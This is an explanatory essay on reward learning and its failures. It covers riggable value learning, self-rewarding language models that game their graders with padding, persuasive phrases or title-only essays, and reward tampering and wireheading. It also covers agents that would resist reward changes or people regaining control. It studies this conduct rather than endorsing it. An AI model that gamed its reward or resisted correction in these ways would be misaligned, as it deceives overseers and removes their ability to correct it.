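In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u of every step. The agent never observes θ, but it receives observations whose probabilities depend on it. An ideal agent would keep a probability for every possible θ and update them all by Bayes' rule. A simpler agent can use the ordinary prediction-error method, with the observed signal o in place of the reward:

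δ = o + γV(new state) − V(old state)

Its estimates still converge to the true values, at least when it stores a separate value for each state and visits them all often enough, provided that

average of o, given the step = basic value of that step

Suppose healthy eating is what matters, and an apple has a basic value of 1 and a slice of cake −1. If apples give a signal of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the noise averages out and the agent's estimate of the apple's value settles at 1. But if the signal is sweetness, which is 1 for the apple and 2 for the cake, the agent's estimate for cake will approach 2 instead of −1, and eating more cake won't correct it.

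The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since adding a potential-based bonus to a correct signal would violate the condition without changing the best policy. Sweetness causes a more serious error because it reverses the agent's preference between the two foods.

The simple agent that learns from sweetness also makes the same updates and choices as an agent whose goal is sweetness. Treating reward as evidence makes a practical difference only if the agent has other evidence, such as a calorie label, and can let that evidence override the reward signal. People often have both, which lends some support to de Font-Reaulx's view.

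It is less clear why the target for someone who loves cake should be health rather than sweetness. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. Under this definition, a man called Kurt could optimise for holiness even if nothing were holy. The definition does not require objective values, and the talk leaves open whether anything in the world makes a person's estimates of value accurate. But without an answer, it is hard to justify calling sugar misleading, or to show that someone who wants above all to visit as many pubs as possible has made a mistake. This is easier for designers of machines, because they can let θ stand for what they want.

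De Font-Reaulx also argues that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't manufacture its own rewards, since it would be creating misleading evidence about its own target. This argument requires the agent to understand that the evidence is misleading. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a straightforward version of the idea fails. Their agent uses rewards to learn which states are valuable. Suppose it can tape its sensor to always read 1. It predicts that it will then see a 1, and it treats any 1 as proof that its current state is worth 1, so it values taping the sensor as highly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

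Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to have the agent predict the sensor's reading after each action in two ways, once from its beliefs about value and once from its model of the sensor. The agent may only take actions for which the two predictions agree. If it is unsure whether the state with the taped sensor is any good, its beliefs about value might give a reading of 1 a probability of one half, while its model of the sensor gives that reading a probability of nearly 1. The agent therefore may not tape the sensor. Someone still has to give the agent beliefs that make the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably.

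### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent can also steer what it learns even when all its sensors work. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child can ask only one parent. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because success in banking is easier to achieve.

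If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it will ask its mother. It learns nothing from her answer, but it has picked its own reward function by picking whom to ask. It would ask her even if doing so reduced its reward by 1 under either career, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function that it will end up with on average:

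average learned reward function = Σ P(history | policy) × [Σ P(R | history) × R]

The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy from any point onwards. In the example, asking the mother gives the banker's reward function and asking the father gives the doctor's, so the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if it meets a stricter condition. The right reward function must depend only on what the world is like, and the agent's belief about it must be an ordinary estimate based on evidence:

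P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history)

Suppose the right career is, by definition, the one the mother would recommend, and the child thinks she is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". If the child asks her, its probability for banking will go to 1 or 0 with equal chances, so the expected probability is one half, the same as if it doesn't ask. If the child already knows that she would say "doctor", its probability for banking is already 0, and avoiding the conversation doesn't change that. The child can't expect any action to push its belief one way, because evidence that could raise the belief could also lower it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this "conservation of expected ethics".

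Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

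Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step away and the mother is two steps away, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The right career is the one the mother would name. The standard agent stays undecided until it hears an answer, then adopts the first one it hears. The other agent treats the mother's answer as a fact about the world.

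| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its true reward | Agent that learns a fact | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Fetches the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 on average | Asks the mother | 5.0 on average |

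In the first case, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but her answer doesn't count until the agent hears it. The detour to hear it is a waste under either career. In the second case, the agent avoids asking because it can count half the value of the money while it is undecided, which gives it 4.9 by its own calculation.

Dewey's rule is vulnerable to the same problem because it uses the probabilities the agent will have after a history the agent helped bring about. The rule needs a further condition on how those probabilities can change.

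Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise the reward that they will write on a piece of paper in an hour. The agent could write on the paper first. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward they would have written had they never switched it on, nothing the agent writes is evidence of what that reward is. But the agent then has to work out what people would have written in a situation that never happened, which may be much harder than reading a piece of paper.

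### Somebody has to say what the evidence means

All these methods need a rule that connects the signals with the hidden quantity, and Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that an agent can't do without one. They describe a household robot that gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. Suppose it gets the same reading for baking a cake. Baking might be good and the shower reading a fault, but it could just as easily be the other way round. The robot would see the same readings in both worlds, so it could never learn from experience which one it is in.

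Their theorem is about an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the true rewards. If any observed reward is compatible with any true reward, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

A wrong rule can be worse than admitting ignorance. Suppose someone mistakenly tells the lava robot that its designer also tested her reward on a second map, where the robot had to cross either two squares of lava or six of dirt. Her written reward would have sent it across the lava. If lava were really worth −11, that route would have scored −22, when she could easily have written a reward that sent the robot across the dirt for −6. The robot concludes that she is very unlikely to have made that mistake. By the same formula as before, the probability that lava is dangerous falls from one third to about one in nine million.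 The robot plans for the worst case among samples from its beliefs, but a few thousand samples will almost certainly include none in which lava is dangerous, so it walks into the lava.

The robot's inference is correct, given what it was told. More careful reasoning wouldn't have helped, and a more skilful designer, with a higher β, would have made the robot even more confident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge related limits in inverse reward design. If none of the robot's candidate rewards is close to the true one, the robot can't learn it. Their model also treats a designer's errors as independent, whereas real designers may repeat the same mistake. Learning by watching people has similar risks. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a robot that misreads something its supervisor does in one place as a wish to stay there, and so greatly overrates that place.

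A defender can reply that specifying how people make mistakes is easier than writing a perfect reward. One good model of designers could work for many tasks, and the robot that assumed a moderately competent human did well without an exact model. This reply seems right for small errors, but it doesn't help with the false record of a second map, which leaves the robot without the doubt that would lead it to ask.

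The natural safeguard is to let people correct the rule while the agent is running, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that this makes the learning process almost certainly riggable, because the agent can influence the people who make the corrections. To avoid this with an uninfluenceable process, designers would have to specify correctly what counts as evidence, down to what "asking" and "parent" mean, before seeing any of the agent's mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise that is "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

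## Can a system supply its own reward? Evidence from language models

All the value-learning agents needed someone to specify what their evidence meant. Since 2024, many researchers have tried to remove that need by training language models on rewards the models produce themselves. Unlike GPT-4 in Eureka, which wrote reward functions for robots, these models reward their own answers. The experiments are the largest test so far of whether a system can supply its own reward and still improve at anything besides earning that reward.

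Most of the models did improve at first. With longer training, many went on earning more reward while their answers got worse.

### How a language model learns from a score

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it draws the next token at random according to its policy, which is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible next tokens.

To train the model, developers have it write several answers to the same question and give each a score. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each score with the group's average, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first is 0.75 above it and the rest are 0.25 below. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from that question. Another method, DPO, takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more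 likely relative to the worse one.

An automatic checker can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on a program. Essays have no such check, so developers often use a judge, a language model with written instructions for scoring.

### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model using grades it gave its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of five, three times. They used DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest-graded one, and the improved model wrote and graded the answers in the next round.

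After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo 20.4% of the time, up from 9.9%. The model also became a slightly better judge, as its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although it had received no further examples of grading.

Some of the gain may be due to the answers more than doubling in length, because judges tend to favour long ones. But the researchers also preferred the later models when they compared 50 sets of answers blind. Gains in maths and reasoning were small, and scores on one test of factual questions fell from 35.5 to 31.9. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

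The model also depended on people for its grading scheme. Before it had seen any grading examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time under one set of grading instructions and 26.6% under another.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had a model grade both its own answers and its own grading. The idea was that answers soon stop improving unless the model also gets better at grading. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each one 11 times. For the answer whose grades varied most, it compared its judgements in pairs and picked the one it considered more accurate in each pair. The model then learned to judge better from these choices, which served as a meta-reward, a reward for judgements instead of answers.

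After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the meta-reward, the same procedure raised it to 35.5%.

But the model soon became bad at evaluating its own judgements. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 97.7% one round later. The judge therefore learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Grading the judgements also required a standard, and nothing outside the model kept that standard accurate.

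### A judge whose instructions change

*Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta Policy Optimization, a method that divides these roles between three models. A small model writes essays, and a larger one grades them using a rubric. After every ten batches of training, the third model reads some of the essays and their grades, looks for mistakes and loopholes, and writes a more detailed rubric.

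A fixed rubric can fail badly. When a 72-billion-parameter judge used a fixed rubric written by experts, the small model learned to submit only a title, which often scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeat runs failed too. Title-only essays and answers in Chinese also appeared when the rubric could change, but the third model detected them and closed the loophole.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the finished models' essays head to head and turned the results into ratings like those used in chess. The ratings are comparable only within a column:

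| Rubric | Smaller judge (32 billion) | Larger judge (72 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 794 | 889 |
| Fixed, simple | 984 | 1,111 |
| Fixed, written by experts | 1,084 | 706 |
| Rewritten during training | 1,168 | 1,244 |

The changing rubric also beat one that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs. It helped much less in maths, raising accuracy from 48.8% to 50.4%. About half of the grades there came from checking against known answers.

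These results are good evidence that a changing rubric is harder to exploit than a fixed one. They are weaker evidence that a system can supply its own reward, because the small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could learn new information from judges more than 20 times its size.

*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains a language model without a stronger teacher. One model learns to write a rubric for each question, and a small, fixed judge applies it. The rubric writer receives a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to rank a pair of answers correctly, and 0 otherwise. The pairs come entirely from the trained model's output, so no outside judge confirms which answer is better.

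Even an accurate judge can be a poor source of reward. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that a judge that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may not be able to tell apart the answers a model writes later in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first led to better-rated models, but in one setting 94% of the best model's answers opened with the same line.

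### Asking the model whether it is right

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, replace the rubric with a question such as "Is the answer correct?" An evaluator reads the solution, and the reward depends on how likely it is to reply "Yes":

reward = ln P("Yes")

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69. With several questions or evaluators, the reward is a weighted sum.

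In the main experiment, the model was its own evaluator. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as fast as when it trained on the true answers.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and to repeat its final answer many times. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned to write in ways that led most of the evaluators to accept its answers.

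Giving the evaluator the true answer worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the true answer in 10% of evaluations, and fell only slightly at 1%. Rentschler and Roberts think these cases keep the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting.

The logarithm may also help explain why so few are enough. Suppose a persuasive phrase raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99, which increases the reward by about 0.1. An evaluator given the true answer might assign "Yes" a probability of only 0.0001, for a reward of −9.2, which would outweigh more than 90 of those small gains.

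### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Some methods have no judge at all. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model for being confident. At each token they measure how far the model's probabilities are from giving every token an equal chance, and then average over the answer:

confidence = average over tokens of KL(equal chances ‖ model's probabilities)

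With only four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each give a confidence of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.1.

Another method rewards agreement among a model's own answers. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. *TTRL* (2025) used this method to train models on test questions without the solutions, and reported results close to those from training on the true answers.

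Zhao and colleagues compared these rewards on a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 7,500 maths problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Reward | GSM8K | Harder maths (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Matching the true answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Matching the most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

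In maths, models trained on self-made rewards did nearly as well as those trained on the true answers. The confidence reward also helped with programming, which was not part of the training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward applies to the whole text, not just the final answer, so the model learns to explain its reasoning before it writes code.

The models probably didn't learn much new maths this way. A smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1% when it was rewarded for confidence, but it had started out responding to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Much of the gain probably came from learning to respond properly.

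Zhao and colleagues also tried measuring confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to end its answers with an extra problem that it had already solved, which raised its reward while accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current model measured its own confidence, and they concluded that updating the measure prevents this exploitation. Longer experiments by other researchers suggest that updating only delays the decline.

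### How a popular mistake becomes a certain one

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what rewards for agreement do to a model. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. Training normally includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current policy. The policy that best balances reward and penalty gives that answer with probability

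p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is such that e^(1/β) = 2, and the model's most common answer to some question is wrong. If each round of training reaches the best policy, the answers change like this:

| Round | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |
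| 4 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.91 while accuracy falls from 35% to 5%. If the most common answer had been correct, the same calculation would have raised accuracy from 40% to 91%. Real updates move the model only part of the way each time, but He and colleagues prove that it still converges to giving its initial majority answer every time, provided that this answer remains the majority answer and each update makes it more likely.

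They call this sharpening and show that rewards for confidence also sharpen what a model already favours. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* similarly concluded that its model was making better use of existing knowledge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) models self-reward mathematically as the log-probability the model gives to its own answer, so training shifts probability towards answers that were already likely.

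He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding it for confidence in its answers. On 22 of them, training only made the model surer of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Its answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### How long the gains last

He and colleagues then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, rewarding agreement worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tested five self-made rewards and tuned four training settings, but performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

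The rewards failed in different ways. One reward was the probability of the entire answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Rewards based on average certainty per token led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Agreement and the confidence measure used by Zhao and colleagues declined most slowly.

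Over 600 updates, training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that a model can adapt to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. Agreement is therefore a fairly safe reward for adapting a model to a small set of questions it has to answer, as in *TTRL*, but a poor one for long general training.

The timing of the collapse also depended on the model. With settings chosen to speed it up, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 updates. Those that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers. All seven were small by today's standards. A stronger model might last longer, but if the theory is right, it would still end up certain of its mistakes.

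### Wrong and random rewards that help

A reward that usually favors wrong answers can still improve a model. In one study, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. The model became more confident in its wrong answers to those problems, but its scores on two sets of competition problems rose. In another experiment, they trained it on single problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, and it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

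So a model can become more decisive in general, which helps wherever it already leans towards the right answer. This may also explain how the models in *TTRL* became more accurate than the majority votes that trained them.

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that even random rewards can raise some scores. Random rewards contain no information about which answer is right, so the improvement has to come from something already in the model or from how the training algorithm works. The effect isn't general, since random rewards caused a collapse when Zhao and colleagues tried them.

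These results make the successes harder to interpret, because a better test score after training on a self-made reward doesn't show that the reward distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Comparing that score with the score of the same model trained on random rewards is a useful check.

### What counts as information from outside

Researchers have tried to make agreement more reliable without adding outside information. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) presents a method that rewards an answer only when agreement is strong and also marks some answers as wrong. This should help with weak majorities, but a strong majority can be wrong too. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a majority vote can't contain more information about whether an answer is correct than the answer itself does. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels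 in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) reported that there was still no formal account of when such votes are reliable, and that this was an obstacle to designing better methods.

A model can also supply its own reward by checking its answers, which is different from counting votes for them. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that 3 × 5 + 7 = 22 takes one line. After about 200 updates, the model began to exploit its own mistakes in checking, but its checks then became more accurate again, and it kept improving at the puzzle. It did much better than when it was rewarded for confidence.

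He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the same model does the checking. The label makes sense if "external" means that the reward depends on whether the sum works out, not on how sure the model was. But the collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment shows that self-checking isn't always enough, probably because checking a word problem often means solving it again. Even on Countdown, the base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions.

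A calculator, a test suite or a proof checker is a safer source of reward because the model's training doesn't change it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses unit tests to correct rewards for unfinished programs. These rewards start as noisy estimates of how likely each part of a program is to lead to a working one. A meta-gradient adjusts the estimates so that a scoring model trained on them better predicts which finished programs pass their tests. Choosing among eight programs with this scoring model solved 80.9% of 131 problems, compared with 77.1% without selection. A scoring model that judged only finished programs solved 79.4%, or two problems fewer than *FunPRM*.

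Outside information can come from existing text as well as from human graders. He et al. describe methods that reward a model for predicting the next words of a text, which already contains the answers.

Rewards based on true answers can also be incomplete. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave models each maths problem with its true answer during training, then with a random wrong answer in the test. One model was rewarded for matching the true answers and another for a "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Both learned to argue for whatever answer they received. A third model's reward came from asking whether its solution led logically from the question to an answer, even if that answer didn't match the correct one. It solved over 80% of the test problems despite the wrong answers it was given. The model could assess its own reasoning well enough to learn from it, but it was Rentschler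 and Roberts who had decided to reward reasoning.

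## Does an agent that can affect its reward stop doing the task?

The language models that graded themselves could raise their reward only through what they wrote, but a robot that can reach its own sensors or code can do it more directly. The can-collecting robot could edit the line of its program that gives +1 per can, or hold one can against its sensor all day. Both are examples of reward tampering, raising the reward by changing the reward function or its inputs instead of doing the task. People call the extreme case wireheading, after experiments in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send a current into their own brains.

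### A box that can fake any input

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave this worry a formal version. They imagined ideally rational agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step, the agent can program the box to replace its real observations with any others. Whether it does so depends on what it is trying to maximise:

| What the agent maximises | What it does with the box |
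|---|---|
| Reward | Sets it to show the highest possible reward |
| Observations of a goal being reached | Sets it to show the goal |
| Correct predictions of its own inputs | Sets it to show something easy to predict |
| Knowledge of the world | Leaves it alone, because faked inputs contain no information |

In a further version, the environment can also change the agent's code. Once the box supplies the maximum reward, the main remaining risk to a reward maximiser is a change to its code. Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, it would behave exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. So a wireheading agent might not stay passive, because people who want to regain control of it threaten its reward.

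These agents are mathematical ideals that can work out the effects of an action without having tried it. The argument shows what an agent that understands the box should do to maximise its observed reward, but not whether a limited learner would ever find out what the box can do.

### Rewriting the rule or fooling the sensor

Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna (2021) distinguished two kinds of tampering that need different remedies. An agent can change the reward function itself, or it can corrupt the information that goes into it.

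Their remedy for the first kind is to have the agent judge plans by its current reward function. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a full battery and can choose among three plans. It can keep collecting cans, which is worth 13.8, as before. It can spend one step rewriting its reward function to give 100 at every step, then park in a cupboard. Or it can spend one step taping cans to its sensor, so that the sensor registers two new cans per step, then park in the cupboard.

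| Plan | Judged by the function in force at each future step | Judged by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Collect cans | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Rewrite the rule | 900 | 0 |
| Tape cans to the sensor | 18 | 18 |

Under the present reward function, rewriting the rule is worthless because the robot would then collect no cans. But this remedy doesn't prevent the robot from taping the sensor, because the present function takes sensor readings as its input and will score the taped sensor's readings highly.

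For this second kind of tampering, Everitt and his co-authors suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of directly from a sensor. A robot that remembers taping the cans there knows it isn't collecting anything. This remedy depends on the beliefs staying accurate.

Judging plans by the present function also gives an agent a reason to resist changes to that function. Suppose the designers plan to switch the robot from collecting cans to collecting bottles tomorrow. Collecting bottles is worth nothing by its present function, so the robot has a reason to prevent the switch. One variant of the remedy avoids this by having the agent plan as if its later self will still use the present function, even if someone changes it. The robot then has no reason to cause the change or to prevent it. But it may plan badly, for example by starting a long job that its later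 self will abandon.

All of this applies to an agent that predicts the results of its plans and scores them before acting. Many agents instead try an action, receive whatever reward the current mechanism produces, and become more likely to repeat the action if the reward was high. Because they don't score plans before acting, they never reject a plan for scoring badly under the old reward function.

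### Why a trained agent might not care about reward

In 2022 Alex Turner challenged the premise that an agent trained on reward will end up wanting reward, arguing that "reward is not the optimization target". During training, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation may have nothing to do with reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes Turner's example of a robot with an internal rule like "if there is rubbish near the centre of view, run the grabbing routine". Each reward for tidying strengthens the rule, even if the robot has no concept of reward.

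Suppose someone trains such a robot in an office where it can't reach its own code, and later leaves a terminal unlocked. The robot never received reward for tampering during training, so training has not strengthened any tendency to tamper. If the robot can foresee what editing its reward would do, it has a reason to leave the terminal alone, because the edit would make it stop picking up rubbish.

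One reply is that reward matches the task only as well as the designer managed to arrange. Whenever the two differ during training, a policy that pursues reward earns more of it than a policy that does the task, so training should gradually favour pursuing reward. Turner's robot will stay interested in rubbish only if such mismatches are rare or it never encounters them.

The answer also depends on the kind of agent. Turner's argument was mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. An agent that chooses each action by predicting future reward, like Ring and Orseau's, is designed to seek reward.

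Part of the dispute is about words, because "What does reinforcement learning optimise?" can mean what the training algorithm pushes towards or what the trained policy pursues. Hardly anyone thinks these must be the same. The rest is about how often training produces a policy that pursues reward. Turner seems right that it doesn't have to, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it won't.

### Taking a drug to block a reward

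People are the most familiar example of agents that learn from reward and sometimes refuse it. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes points out that many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score such a drug very highly, but people judge plans by a learned value function, which gives the drug a low score.

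Some people go further and alter their own reward. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. These people tamper with their reward in the opposite direction from the rat with its lever, because they change their reward function to agree with values they have already acquired.

Someone who expects to lose their health and marriage to addiction may simply be predicting less reward in the long run, so the case doesn't prove that people value something other than reward. It does show that an agent can know about a large, easily available reward and stay away from it, which refutes the idea that every reward learner will pursue such a reward.

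This is not entirely reassuring either. We approve of the alcoholic's choice because we see it from the person's side. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine instead being the programmer who wrote the reward function. A machine that edits its reward to protect values it has picked up is hard to predict. If the edit has changed how reward works, the designers can't correct it by giving the machine a low reward afterwards.

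### Four needs and twelve numbers

These arguments don't settle what an ordinary learning agent does when tampering is one of its actions. In an earlier paper, Metoyer gave agents a hand-designed homeostatic reward, which gives reward for reducing needs, and an easy action that reset the needs. The agents learned to press the reset and stopped solving their puzzle, even though solving it was optimal under that reward. The November 2026 study examines whether a reward from the twelve-number search would do any better.

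The twelve numbers describe four needs, one for each kind of event that can earn reward. Each need has a weight, an amount by which the event relieves it, and a refill rate. Every need h starts an episode at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. As in the theory of bodily needs, the reward for any event is the fall in a drive V, which here is

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

The agent receives this reward on top of the ordinary reward for solving the puzzle. The search took 1,560 training runs, of which 1,440 scored 240 candidates and 120 retested the six finalists. These are the weights in the reward that CMA-ES, the adaptive search method, produced:

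| Event | Weight | Reward for the first occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | about 0.14 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | about 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | about 0.24 |
| Door or box | 0.406 | about 0.10 |

A single event fully satisfies each need, and only the need for new views returns. The agent therefore gets one reward per episode for picking something up, one for dropping something and one for a door or box. These rewards suit the two training puzzles, which both involve fetching a key and opening a door.

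Metoyer measured learning by "area", which is the success rate averaged over the whole training run. An agent that succeeded from the first moment would score 1. With 20 new runs for each combination, the mean areas were:

| Added reward | Locked-door puzzle (used in search) | Unlock-and-pick-up puzzle (used in search) | Key-in-a-side-room puzzle (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
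| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

On the unseen puzzle, 4 of 20 runs with the CMA-ES reward succeeded reliably, compared with all 20 runs with the hand-designed reward. But the hand-designed reward was built with knowledge of that puzzle, since it counted only picking up keys and opening the door that had been locked at the start. On the unlock-and-pick-up puzzle, where the hand-designed reward had to use general events, it did far worse than the CMA-ES reward.

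Metoyer suggests that the unseen puzzle exposes a weakness in rewarding the agent only once for opening a door. The puzzle has several doors, and the agent may earn its single reward by opening one that only leads to the key. The hand-designed reward stays in effect until the locked door opens. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two rewards differed both in which events they counted and in whether the need for doors refilled.

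### A button that pays everything at once

The drive reward has a ceiling. Over an episode of T steps, without discounting, the rewards cancel in the same way as potential-based bonuses and leave only V₀ − V_T. Since all four weights are positive, the final drive can't be below zero, so the total can't exceed the starting drive:

V₀ = (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) × 0.5² ≈ 0.64

The ceiling on reward still holds if the need for new views grows back. As the need grows, the drive rises and the agent loses reward, so the next new view only returns what it lost. Metoyer proves that the ceiling also holds when future rewards are discounted.

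For the tampering test, Metoyer turned an action that normally does nothing into a free reset, which sets all four needs to zero. Taking it on the first step reduces the drive from 0.64 to 0 and gives the agent the whole 0.64 as reward immediately. Without the reset, the agent has to find a key, drop something and operate a door to get most of that reward, and it gets it later. At the study's discount factor of 0.99 per step, the 0.24 reward for a drop is worth only about 0.15 if it comes fifty steps into the episode.

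Metoyer publicly registered the prediction that learning would collapse, then trained new agents on the locked-door puzzle with and without the reset, 20 runs each:

| | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean learning area | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the puzzle | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Drive reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Share of steps on the reset action, last tenth of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

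The agents gave up most of their success at the puzzle for about 0.045 more drive reward per episode. They could have earned both rewards by pressing the button once, which carried no penalty, and then solving the puzzle.

A likely explanation is that the reset removed the agent's guidance. The rewards for keys and doors were there to lead it towards a solution that it would rarely find by chance. Once it has pressed the button, those events bring no reward, and only the distant reward for finishing remains. That would make it about as badly off as an agent with no added reward. It did even worse, with an area of 0.136 against 0.286, though these figures come from different sets of runs and Metoyer had not planned a formal test of the difference.

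"Wireheading" is a slightly misleading word for how these agents behaved, because it suggests a rat that does little except press its lever. An agent choosing at random among the seven available actions would press the reset on 14.3% of its steps, and by the end these agents pressed it less often than that. Their choices were still close to random overall. They seem to have received their reward in advance and never learned the task.

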